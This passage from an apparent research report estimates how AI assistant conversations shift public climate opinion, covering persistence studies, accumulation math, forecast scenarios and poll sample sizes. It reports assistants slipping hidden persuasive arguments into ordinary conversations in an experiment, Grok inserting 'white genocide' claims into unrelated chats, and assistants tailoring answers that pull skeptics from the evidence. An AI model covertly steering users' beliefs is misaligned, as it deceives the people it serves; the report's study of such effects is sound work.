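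### What remains after weeks and months

Experiments on climate and on politics found that similar shares of a conversation's effect remained about a month later. Czarnek and colleagues, whose model addressed each person's main reservation about climate change, found that roughly 35% to 40% of the effect persisted after one month. In the 2025 experiments on UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of the effect remained for one GPT-4o conversation and 42% for another.

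The effect of a short written message may last as well as that of a conversation. *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports a two-wave survey that started with 6,301 US adults. After 26 days, 40% of the effect of a statement about the scientific consensus remained. Conversations may have a larger initial effect, but these figures give no reason to think it fades more slowly.

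Hornsey and colleagues, by contrast, found no durable change in skepticism among the climate skeptics who talked to ChatGPT. The two climate results may be compatible, because Hornsey's initial effects were small. If a conversation moves skeptics by 3 points and 37% of that remains, the lasting effect is 1.1 points. An experiment with 500 people in each of two groups would probably miss an effect that small, because its margin of error would be about 1.9 points even with a good measurement of everyone's initial beliefs.

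In the longest follow-up so far, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 people from their later experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations (typically 10). AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of the initial effect, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3 points (3% to 26%). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

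It therefore looks optimistic to assume, as in the first hypothetical example, that a third of a 10-point change would remain at the end of the year. If 14% remained, conversations with one adult in twenty would raise the national average by 0.07 points instead of about 0.17.

Effects on behavior may not last either. In another of the team's experiments, people who talked to an AI fundraiser gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

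The best-known evidence for lasting effects concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group. Belief had not risen significantly ten days or two months later, and the margin of error at two months allowed for a rise of only about 2.3 points.

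*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that problems with the public dataset made some values hard to reproduce. The researchers say that a reanalysis upholds the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 748 people in the first experiment, down from about 760. They still put the reduction at about 20% of the initial belief and say that it remained after two months. The 16.8-point figure comes from the original version, so the corrected figure may differ somewhat.

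A University of Waterloo study, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed people for eighteen weeks after a GPT-3.5 chatbot had argued for legal kidney markets or free trade. The chatbot used utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative arguments. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after one week. At seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had a detectable effect, but at eighteen weeks there was still a change across all the groups combined. Combining the groups can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one of them, because each type of argument reached only some of the participants.

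Two other experiments had shorter follow-ups. Before their test on basic income, Velez and colleagues had their assistant present social media favorably. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101, or 60%, remained three weeks later, though the margin of error runs from about an eighth of the initial effect to all of it. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, a conversation made participants more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The whole effect remained after 14 days, though the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly half.

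| Researchers or study | Outcome | Follow-up | Share of the initial effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czarnek and colleagues | Climate views | 1 month | 35–40% |
| Hornsey and colleagues | Climate skepticism | Later survey | No durable change |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policies | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Costello and colleagues | One conspiracy theory | 10 days and 2 months | No significant loss |
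| *Durable attitude change using active processing* | Kidney markets, free trade | 1, 7 and 18 weeks | Most at 1 week, some at 18 |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 14 days | All |

### Climate news and opposing messages

A follow-up shows how much of an effect is left but not why the rest disappeared. People may have forgotten what they read or come across the opposite view. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, tested both explanations with news articles about climate change.

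Global Plant Council's *science coverage of climate change can change minds briefly* describes four surveys that researchers ran in the fall of 2020, the last with 2,898 participants. In the first survey, participants read real news articles that presented the scientific consensus. In the second and third, they read another science article, an opinion article skeptical of climate science, an article about the partisan debate over climate, or an article on an unrelated subject. In the fourth, they only answered questions. The researchers ended each survey by asking participants whether climate change is happening and has a human cause, and whether they favored government action and renewable energy.

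Immediately after reading about the science, people held more accurate beliefs and supported government action more. Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused warming changed in the same direction as everyone else. But the gains in accuracy and support had largely disappeared by the later surveys.

Skeptical opinion articles reversed the gains in accuracy. George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022) reports that Republicans and people who denied climate change were more likely than Democrats to reject the consensus after reading such articles. The articles about partisan conflict had no measurable effect, so reminding readers that the parties disagree seems to do less damage than arguing against the science.

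In an older experiment with 2,167 people, *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, telling people about the scientific consensus raised their estimate of agreement among scientists by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when people also saw a message disputing the consensus. People who saw only the disputing message lowered their estimate by 9 points.

Accepting climate science gives people limited protection against the effect of repetition. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, ran two experiments with people who accepted climate science. Participants were more likely to believe claims that matched their views, but seeing a claim again made it seem truer, by about the same amount for skeptical claims as for scientific ones. Someone who asks an assistant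 about natural cycles once may hear a neighbor's natural-cycles argument every week, and so be exposed to the neighbor's claim far more often.

A retained share measured in ordinary life already includes some of the effect of opposing messages, because participants keep reading the news and talking to neighbors between surveys. A forecaster who starts from 37% and then subtracts more for opposing messages would count them twice. An adjustment makes sense only if people will hear more or fewer such messages than the participants did, for example during an election campaign.

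Assistants can supply the opposing message too. Suppose ChatGPT tells a rancher in March that humans are causing dangerous warming, and in May, after he mentions his doubts, Grok tells him the danger is exaggerated. The second answer could undo the effect of the first, much as the opinion articles did. Tailored positions could therefore shorten the effects of accurate answers people received elsewhere.

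### Why the studies disagree

Costello's participants kept nearly all of their change in belief, while Hackenburg's lost most of theirs. This difference may be partly due to the kind of belief involved. A conspiracy theory often depends on a few specific claims, and a person who learns that one of them is false can remember that. People keep hearing new arguments about broader questions, such as climate policy. Even in Costello's first experiment, general belief in conspiracy theories, measured across 15 of them, fell by only 3 points in the group that discussed a specific theory.

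The size of an effect and how long it lasts are separate questions. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* describes the effect of a consensus message on beliefs as short-run and reports no increase in donations or in the view that policy action is warranted. In the 26-day study, the effect of a similar message lasted best among people who were doubtful or dismissive of climate change, although one would expect them to return to their old views soonest. A forecaster therefore has no good basis for assuming that skeptics retain a smaller share of the initial effect than other segments.

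Dropout can make the share of an effect that lasts look too large or too small. Suppose a conversation raises agreement by 8 points among the 60% of participants who later return and by 3 points among the rest, for an average of 6 points. If the people who return keep half of their gain, or 4 points, dividing 4 by 6 gives 67%, but the correct figure for those people is 4/8, or 50%. The 14% figure from the ten-month follow-up doesn't have this error because Hackenburg and colleagues calculated both effects from the same conversations. About 69% of participants returned, and people who had talked to AI returned as often as those who had talked to a human. Costello and colleagues used a stricter check, assuming that the 14% of participants who were missing had gone back to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points.

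Repeated questioning may make effects look more durable than they are. Costello's participants rated the same statement before the conversation, right after it, ten days later and two months later. Someone who remembers answering 40 right after the conversation may answer 40 again to be consistent. The control group doesn't correct for this, since its members remember answers that no conversation had changed. A better design would question different people at different dates. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* used a similar design to test a text that prepared readers for climate misinformation. Participants then saw a misleading petition immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later.

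Some of the initial effect may also be politeness towards the researchers, which probably wears off within ten months. If 3 of the 12.9 points in Hackenburg's experiments were politeness, the real initial effect was 9.9 points and the retained share was 19% instead of 14%. This makes no difference to a forecast of opinion ten months later, because 19% of 9.9 and 14% of 12.9 are both about 1.9 points. It does matter if the forecaster combines the initial effect from one study with the retained share from another.

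### How monthly conversations add up

A forecast for a year of use depends on what happens to the effect after the first follow-up. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, and 37% of each conversation's effect is left a month later. That 37% could keep shrinking at the same rate, or it could be permanent.

The accumulation multiplier is the total effect just after the last conversation, divided by the effect of a single conversation. Both calculations below assume that each conversation, from the first to the twelfth, adds the same amount.

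With steady fading, the newest conversation counts in full, the one before it counts for 0.37, the one before that for 0.37², and so on:

M = 1 + 0.37 + 0.37² + … + 0.37^11

Multiplying both sides by 0.37 gives

0.37 × M = 0.37 + 0.37² + … + 0.37^12

Subtracting the second line from the first removes everything except the first and last terms:

0.63 × M = 1 − 0.37^12

M = (1 − 0.37^12) / 0.63 ≈ 1.6

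If the 37% is permanent, the newest conversation counts in full and each of the eleven earlier ones counts for 0.37:

M = 1 + 11 × 0.37 ≈ 5.1

If the effect of each conversation fades steadily, the multiplier reaches 1.5 after the third conversation and hardly grows after that. If a share of each effect is permanent, the multiplier rises by 0.37 every month, to 9.5 after two years. Both curves fit a one-month follow-up equally well, so a forecaster with only that result can't tell whether a year of conversations has 1.6 or 5.1 times the effect of one.

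The ten-month follow-up suggests that the truth lies in between. Steady fading would leave practically nothing after ten months, and a permanent share would leave 37%. Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%, and their margin of error excludes both. A simple curve that fits has a temporary part and a permanent part p:

retained share after t months = p + (1 − p) × s^t

Setting p to 0.14 and the share after one month to 0.37 gives s = (0.37 − 0.14) / 0.86, or about 0.27.

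| | Steady fading | Partly permanent (14%) | Permanent (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after 1 month | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Left after 2 months | 14% | 20% | 37% |
| Left after 3 months | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| Left after 10 months | 0% | 14% | 37% |
| Multiplier after 12 monthly conversations | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.1 |

The partly permanent curve is a reasonable central case, but the margin of error in the ten-month result alone moves its multiplier between about 1.9 and 4.0. The curve also combines one-month and ten-month results from different experiments that used different models, and both experiments were about politics. The 14% may not be permanent. If the effect was still shrinking slowly at ten months, more of it may have remained in earlier months than the curve predicts, which would make the true multiplier higher.

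Most people who ask about climate probably do so much less than once a month, and for them the date of the survey matters more than the multiplier. For someone who has three conversations four months apart, the multiplier just after the last one is 1.0 with steady fading, 1.3 with the partly permanent curve and 1.7 with the permanent one. The curves differ much more in a survey four months later. If each conversation adds 2 points at first, the remaining effect is then 0.04 points with steady fading, 0.8 with the partly permanent curve and 2.2 with the permanent one.

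### Follow-up dates that could separate the curves

A second follow-up two or three months after the conversation would distinguish steady fading from an effect that stays at 37% of its initial size. The two possibilities differ by 23% of the initial effect at two months and 32% at three. For a climate conversation with an initial effect of 5 points, that is only 1.2 and 1.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting these differences, researchers would need about 2,600 people still answering in each group at two months, or 1,400 at three. Waiting until six months would reduce the number to about 1,050, but more people would have dropped out by then.

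It is harder to distinguish a partly permanent effect from one that fades steadily, because most of the effect disappears in both cases. Even at six months, a study would need about 7,500 people per group for a 5-point effect, or about 1,100 for a 13-point effect like those in the political experiments. Researchers could therefore measure the curve's shape on topics where conversations have large effects, then check it on climate at one or two dates.

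An early follow-up would also help. If the effect fades steadily, 79% of it should be left after a week. If only about 40% is left after a week and the same share remains a month later, most of the loss happens within days and the remaining effect lasts longer. Velez and colleagues found a hint of rapid fading in their experiment on basic income. The hidden arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations in the full sample, 0.059 among people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to argue within seven days of the final survey, and 0.099 among those who gave it one within 24 hours. But the people who gave it an opening had brought up the subject themselves, and they may differ from the others in ways that also affect how easily they change their minds.

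A climate experiment could randomly assign each participant to a single follow-up at one week, one month, three months or ten months. Each date would need its own comparison group. The researchers should also ask what participants have since read or asked an assistant about climate, because people who became curious during the experiment may have looked for more information.

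## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A forecaster estimates the effect on a whole population by multiplying exposure by effect for each kind of person and adding up the results. Researchers have done this for vaccine content on Facebook and for chatbots in election campaigns. Both calculations depend heavily on how much of an effect measured in a survey carries over to ordinary life.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

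In 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much content on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They reasoned that a story has a large impact only if many people see it and it changes their minds.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 people saw either a neutral post or one of 40 debunked claims. Seeing a single false claim lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second, 10,122 people took part in a test of 90 widely shared vaccine articles. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people, whether or not the headline was true.

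The team used these results to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They then weighted each prediction by the link's number of views.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.037 for each of Facebook's 233 million US users. At 1.5 points per view, they lowered intentions by

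0.037 × 1.5 ≈ 0.06 points per user

which is close to the 0.05 points in CIDRAP's *Study*. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine did less damage per view, but they lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user because so many more people saw them. One accurate but suggestive headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had 54.9 million views.

Multiplying by views treats a headline in a Facebook feed as if it had the same effect as one a survey participant agreed to read. It also treats ten headlines as having ten times the effect of one, and the effect as never fading. VaccineNation calls the total a lower bound because the data left out videos, photos and text posts, but the total is a lower bound only if the estimated effect per view is not too high.

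Estimates of how intentions translate into behavior are even rougher. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gives a "back-of-the-envelope" figure of about 3 million people who might otherwise have been vaccinated. Since 2.3% of 233 million is 5.4 million, her figure implies that only a little more than half of the drop in intentions became a drop in vaccinations.

*The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) measured the effect of real advertising campaigns by surveying treatment and control groups that represented the people each campaign reached, which avoids the assumption about survey participants. It then multiplied the effect by the number of people who received the advertisements.

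### Chatbots in election campaigns

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025), calculates the cost per persuaded voter. In its first experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points a month later. The team had to decide how much of that 5-point effect would remain outside a survey.

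The researchers asked 12 experts what share of a video advertisement's effect would survive. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, 1%, which reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. At 5 cents per view, persuading one voter would then cost $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. Each conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68 to arrange, which gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter.

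The comparison reverses if both methods keep 14% of their effect, with an advertisement costing about $7 per persuaded voter and a chatbot $341 to $526. Using the same percentage for both might underestimate chatbots, because people who choose to talk to one may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to end. But the team acknowledged that 100% could be too high for chatbots, because the survey participants were more willing to engage than people who came through advertisements.

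They also estimated how far the method could spread. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of $1 to talk to the chatbot, 73 wrote at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw the offer, that rate would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

Chatbots have since become more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven newer models outperformed campaign advertisements in two survey experiments. This raises the effect per conversation but not the number of people who have these conversations.

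### The formula

For climate answers, the change in the average belief of all adults is

Δ = Σ_s Σ_a w_s × q_sa × d_sa × M_sa

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the change on the date of the forecast, in points on a 100-point scale of agreement with the consensus position.
- s stands for a segment and a for an assistant. The two Σ signs mean adding up over every combination of the two.
- w_s is the segment's share of adults.
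- q_sa is the share of that segment who ask that assistant about climate during the year.
- d_sa is the effect of one conversation, given the answer this assistant gives this segment, compared with what the person would otherwise have read or done.
- M_sa is the accumulation multiplier, here the total effect left on the forecast date divided by the effect of one conversation.

The forecaster adds Δ to the projection without AI. If the projected average agreement is 65.0 and Δ is 0.04, the forecast is 65.04. Leaving out w_s and the sum over segments gives the change within one segment. People should stay in their starting segment, because otherwise someone persuaded by an assistant could move to another segment and disappear from the calculation.

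To avoid counting people with several assistants twice, the forecaster can count each person only under the assistant they use most for climate questions.

The multiplier depends on the survey date. For someone with three conversations four months apart, it averages about 0.6 over all possible dates, using the partly permanent curve from the previous section.

To convert the result into a poll percentage, a forecaster can use a persuasion rate, the share of people who did not already hold a view and adopt it because of a message. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, gives the standard formula for calculating this rate from a change in the population. Rearranged and simplified, it becomes

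change in share = persuasion rate × share exposed × share of those exposed who did not already hold the view

Suppose 5% of adults ask an assistant, 30% of them did not already accept that humans cause warming, and 5% of those are still persuaded on the survey date. The share who accept the human cause then rises by 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.075 percentage points. That is about 195,000 of roughly 260 million American adults, but the change is too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

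### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, every assistant gives everyone the consensus position. In the second, only Grok accommodates skeptics, here meaning the Doubtful and the Dismissive. In the third, all assistants accommodate them. The scenarios use these assumptions:

| Group | Share of adults | Ask in a year | Effect of a consensus answer | Effect of an accommodating answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
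| Alarmed | 26% | 10% | +0.5 | – |
| Concerned | 28% | 3% | +3 | – |
| Cautious and Disengaged | 24% | 3% | +3 | – |
| Doubtful and Dismissive | 22% | 3% | +2 | −3 |

The shares of the Alarmed, Concerned and Cautious come from the 2024 survey. The shares of adults in the Disengaged segment (6%) and the two skeptical segments (22%) are assumptions, as are all the figures for asking. The effects of consensus answers are within the provisional ranges given earlier, and the −3 is deliberately pessimistic. The multiplier is 0.6 for everyone, and 20% of the skeptics who ask use Grok.

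For skeptics in the second scenario, the average effect of a conversation is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3), or 1 point. Since 3% of them ask, their group average changes by 0.03 × 1 × 0.6, or 0.018 points.

| Change after a year, in points | Everyone gets the consensus position | Only Grok accommodates skeptics | All assistants accommodate skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | +0.030 | +0.030 | +0.030 |
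| Concerned | +0.054 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Cautious and Disengaged | +0.054 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Doubtful and Dismissive | +0.036 | +0.018 | −0.054 |
| All adults | +0.044 | +0.040 | +0.024 |
| Distance between the Alarmed and the skeptics | −0.006 | +0.012 | +0.084 |

The national average rises in all three scenarios, even when every assistant pushes skeptics away from the evidence. The gap between the Alarmed and the skeptics shrinks slightly in the first scenario and grows in the other two.

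Each total is the difference between a scenario and a world without assistants. The forecaster subtracts the first scenario's total from the others to find the effect of tailoring alone. Tailoring by Grok lowers the national average by 0.004 points, and tailoring by all assistants lowers it by 0.020.

If an accommodating answer instead moves skeptics 1 point towards the consensus, the skeptics' average rises by 0.018 points in the third scenario, half as much as it would with uniform answers.

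A simple calculation confirms how small Grok's influence on the average is. Suppose 8% of adults use Grok, 10% of those users ask about climate, 22% of those who ask are skeptics, and each skeptic moves 3 points:

0.08 × 0.10 × 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.005 points

This estimate does not account for fading. Even if every Grok user asked about climate, the result would be only 0.05 points. But many people are affected, about 460,000 American adults (0.08 × 0.10 × 0.22 of the total).

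### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single result such as 0.044 looks far more precise than it is. A forecaster can show the uncertainty by giving each input a range and drawing values at random:

1. Draw one value for each input from its range.
2. Put the values into the formula and record the result.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.

The middle 90% of the results then form the forecast's range.

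For the first scenario, the formula needs only the share of adults who ask, the average effect among them and the multiplier. Reasonable 90% ranges are 2% to 15% for the share, 0.6 to 3.6 points for the effect and 0.25 to 1.2 for the multiplier. The multiplier is 0.25 if the effect fades steadily and 1.2 if it stays at 37%.

Inputs like these are as likely to be half the central value as double it, which a lognormal distribution describes. For a product of independent lognormal inputs, the forecaster can check the random draws by hand. If R is the top of a range divided by the bottom, then

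(ln R of the result)² = (ln 7.5)² + (ln 6)² + (ln 4.8)² ≈ 4.1 + 3.2 + 2.5

The result's R is therefore about 23, which gives a 90% range of about 0.01 to 0.2 points around a central value of 0.044. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would give a range of 0.003 to 0.65. That is too wide, because three independent inputs are rarely all extreme in the same direction.

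The share of people who ask accounts for the most uncertainty (42%), followed by the effect per conversation (33%) and the multiplier (25%). If AI companies published exact counts of people who ask about climate, the range would shrink from 23-fold to 11-fold.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a stronger case for exposure by noting that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Allen's Facebook data fit this pattern well. However, the essay compares messages with one another, whereas a forecaster is uncertain about a single quantity. For climate conversations, the effect is almost as uncertain as the exposure.

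For polarization, the most important input is instead how skeptics react to an accommodating answer. In the third scenario, the number of skeptics who ask affects the size of the change, but only their reaction determines its direction. Changing that reaction from −3 to +1 changes the skeptics' average from −0.054 to +0.018. The draws for this input have to include negative values. A lognormal distribution is always positive, so it would leave out the main uncertainty, which is the direction of the reaction.

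### When the inputs depend on each other

Multiplying national averages overstates the effect, because people who ask about climate tend to have the least room to change. In the scenarios, 4.8% of adults ask, and the average effect of a consensus answer across all adults would be 2.1 points. Multiplying these by 0.6 gives 0.062 points, 40% more than the correct 0.044. Calculating each segment separately corrects this, but the same error can arise within a segment if, for example, the most curious of the Concerned already know most of what the assistant tells them.

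The bias could also go the other way. In the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments for or against a basic income, Velez and colleagues found larger effects among people who had used the assistant most beforehand, though most differences between subgroups could be due to chance.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, but not the effect of what people then discuss. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot but have very different conversations with it. Likewise, a skeptic who argues with the assistant may get different answers from one who listens. If people who argue are also harder to persuade, researchers who compare conversations by their content will wrongly attribute part of that resistance to the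 answers.

Drawing the share who ask and the multiplier independently at random ignores the connection between them. It is better to draw the total number of conversations first and then decide how to divide it among people. If the evidence suggests 15 climate conversations per 100 adults, these could be 5 people with three conversations each or 15 people with one each. The multiplier is about 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the total effect is the same if each conversation has an equal effect.

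### Effects that pass between people

The formula assumes that an answer affects only the person who reads it. But a rancher may repeat an assistant's explanation of natural cycles to his neighbors.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which took place around the 2024 US presidential election. The 1,265 participants used a five-point scale to rate true and false political statements about immigration, inflation, overpopulation, and fuel and oil. They then read three responses to each statement and could change their rating. All three responses came from people in the control group, while in the treatment group one came from a bot that was told whether the statement was true and fitted its argument to the participant's predicted news sources and style of reasoning. Everyone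 then chose three accounts to follow, and the process ran for three rounds.

Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth in the treatment group and 0.10 in the control group. The difference of 0.25 equals about 6 points on a 100-point scale. In the treatment group, 70% followed the bot at least once. They also followed people with more accurate beliefs, on average 1.55 points from the truth, compared with 2.02 in the control group.

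This suggests that an assistant can affect whom people listen to as well as what they believe. But everyone in the treatment group had a bot, so the experiment does not show whether beliefs spread to people without one. It could also exaggerate the change in whom people followed, because the bots may have made the available accounts more accurate. To measure spread, researchers would need to give bots to only some members of certain groups, then compare the members without bots to people in groups that have none.

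An opinion change can spread from person to person without increasing the total change. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) traces the study of opinion in networks to a model by DeGroot, in which people repeatedly average their views with their neighbors'. Suppose an assistant moves one of two friends by 3 points, and each friend then gives the other's view a weight of 10%. The first friend ends up 2.7 points higher and the second 0.3 points higher, so the total is still 3. If the first friend instead keeps the full 3 points while the second gains 0.3, the total rises by 10%. Most American adults rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends, so large increases of this kind seem unlikely at present.

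Simply multiplying the estimates would also miss any threshold below which exposure has little effect. In the simulations in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), AI agents arguing against the prevailing view had a noticeable effect only once there were 40 of them, and very little when they spoke at every eighth step. Real people may behave differently from simulated ones, but the result is a reason to run one version of the forecast in which the effect grows faster than exposure.

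AI answers may also affect opinion by changing what people believe about each other. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions, talking to the ordinary chatbot also brought participants' estimates of what other people would choose closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations. Someone who learns from an assistant that most people accept climate science might speak about it more freely, though the experiment did not test this.

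### Reactions from media and parties

Journalists and politicians may respond to what assistants say, and their responses can reach people who never ask an assistant. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and a column in The New York Times criticized Grok the same month. Coverage like this could make some people trust all assistants less and lead others to try Grok.

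A political party could have a larger influence than the answers. Suppose 45% of adults lean Republican, and party leaders attack assistants for "climate propaganda". If this lowered those adults' agreement with the consensus by an average of 0.1 points, the national average would fall by 0.045 points and cancel the whole gain in the first scenario. The attacks could also make later answers less persuasive. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that language models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased.

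A forecaster has no good data for predicting such reactions. It is probably best to add them as separate scenarios, because including them in the effect per conversation would make that number impossible to check against experiments.

### Better and worse alternatives

An assistant adds little if people would have learned the same thing elsewhere. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes experiments in which people explored questions about crime and vaccine safety with ChatGPT or an internet search. Both groups ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did neither, with no clear difference between the two. A later British study found the same on more topics, including climate change. Chatbots did better than material written by scientific organizations in some experiments and worse in others.

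If half of the people in the first scenario would otherwise have searched the web and learned just as much, the national gain falls from 0.044 to 0.022 points. If they would instead have found sources that misinformed them, the gain would rise above 0.044. The alternative may also differ by segment, because skeptics probably rely on different websites than the Alarmed do.

Most of the experiments used old versions of ChatGPT, so newer assistants that search the web may do better. Tappin also notes that widespread use of chatbots changes the other sources people can use. If assistants reduce visits to news sites, for example, publishers might produce less climate reporting, and people who have never used an assistant would have less of it to read.

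### Why the total may stay small

The best evidence for a small total effect comes from Velez and colleagues, because they measured persuasion during ordinary use. Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote. The margin of error for that estimate includes zero, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

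The assistant had trouble finding opportunities to raise basic income and did so in only 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a subject that fits naturally with talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The share reached 60% only after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app.

On the researchers' full attitude scale, the hidden arguments had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, close to the experts' median of 14% for advertisements. However, a forecaster should not multiply the climate scenarios by a tenth, because the formula already accounts for how few people ask.

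Simon adds in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that attention is scarce, political views are hard to change, and people discount information from sources they distrust. Scarce attention matters less for someone who has just asked a question. The other two points apply to climate skeptics as much as to voters, and may explain why the experiments with skeptics found such small effects.

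Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid using hidden arguments. Participants who received them rated the assistant 0.12 standard deviations more biased and were less willing to recommend it to a friend.

### How the total could become large

Those who expect large effects point to repeated use. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot changed how severely people judged immoral acts, and that the changes lasted at least 14 days. The researchers argue that even subtle effects can accumulate because billions of people rely on chatbots.

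A large number of users does not by itself imply a large change in average opinion. If every person moves by a tenth of a point, the average moves by a tenth of a point, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. For the average to change a lot, a larger share of people have to ask, and they have to ask often enough for the effects to build up. Two weeks is too short to show that the effects would build up, given that only 14% of the effect of political conversations remained after about ten months.

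The formula shows how much would have to change. Suppose half of every segment asked about climate once a month, instead of 10% of the Alarmed and 3% of everyone else asking a few times a year. With the partly permanent curve, the multiplier just after the twelfth conversation is 2.9. Using the same effects per conversation as before, consensus answers would raise the national average by

0.5 × 2.1 × 2.9 ≈ 3 points

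or about 70 times as much as in the first scenario. If all assistants accommodated skeptics, the average would still rise by 1.5 points, but the distance between the Alarmed and the skeptics would grow by about 5. Changes of that size would be visible in good surveys. The true figures would be lower if people kept reading the same facts.

The other reason to expect large effects is that many apps share the same model. If 25 newspapers each lean 5 points in a random direction, their average lean is typically 1 point, because most of the leans cancel out. If 25 apps all run on one model with a 5-point lean, their average lean is the full 5 points. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls this danger "manufactured consensus" and notes that most larger models lean slightly to the left, although they differ on particular issues. It also cites evidence that people resist opposing views less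 when a chatbot presents them, because they consider chatbots less biased than human sources.

Most of the models that Timoneda tested gave answers that matched the scientific consensus on climate, so their common influence currently moves people towards the evidence. That could change quickly, because ChatGPT reaches 44% of American adults and one update could alter the answers they all receive. A similar shift in newspapers would require hundreds of them to change their coverage separately.

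A shared model can also influence people who never ask about climate. According to the work on AI-mediated communication, a slight bias can grow when the same model edits or adds context to what many members of a network write. If a rancher asks an assistant to polish a post about drought and the assistant removes a mention of climate change, the edit affects everyone who reads the post. The formula counts only conversations in which someone receives an answer about climate, so this influence would need a separate term that uses the number of readers instead of the number of people who ask.

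## Testing a forecast against surveys and natural experiments

The first scenario's forecast, a rise of 0.044 points in average agreement over a year, is far too small for opinion polls to confirm. Researchers can more easily test the forecast's assumptions by randomly varying who asks an assistant about climate, or what the assistant knows about the person asking.

### How many people a poll would need

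In April 2026, Yale and George Mason questioned 1,068 adults, and 59% said that global warming is mostly human-caused. The typical error from questioning a sample instead of everyone is the standard error. If p is the share and n the number of people, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.59 × 0.41 / 1,068) ≈ 1.5 points

The difference between two such surveys contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single survey, or 2.1 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points.

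By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if a change is real. The change, d, then has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. Solving for the number of people in each survey gives

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 2.8² / d²

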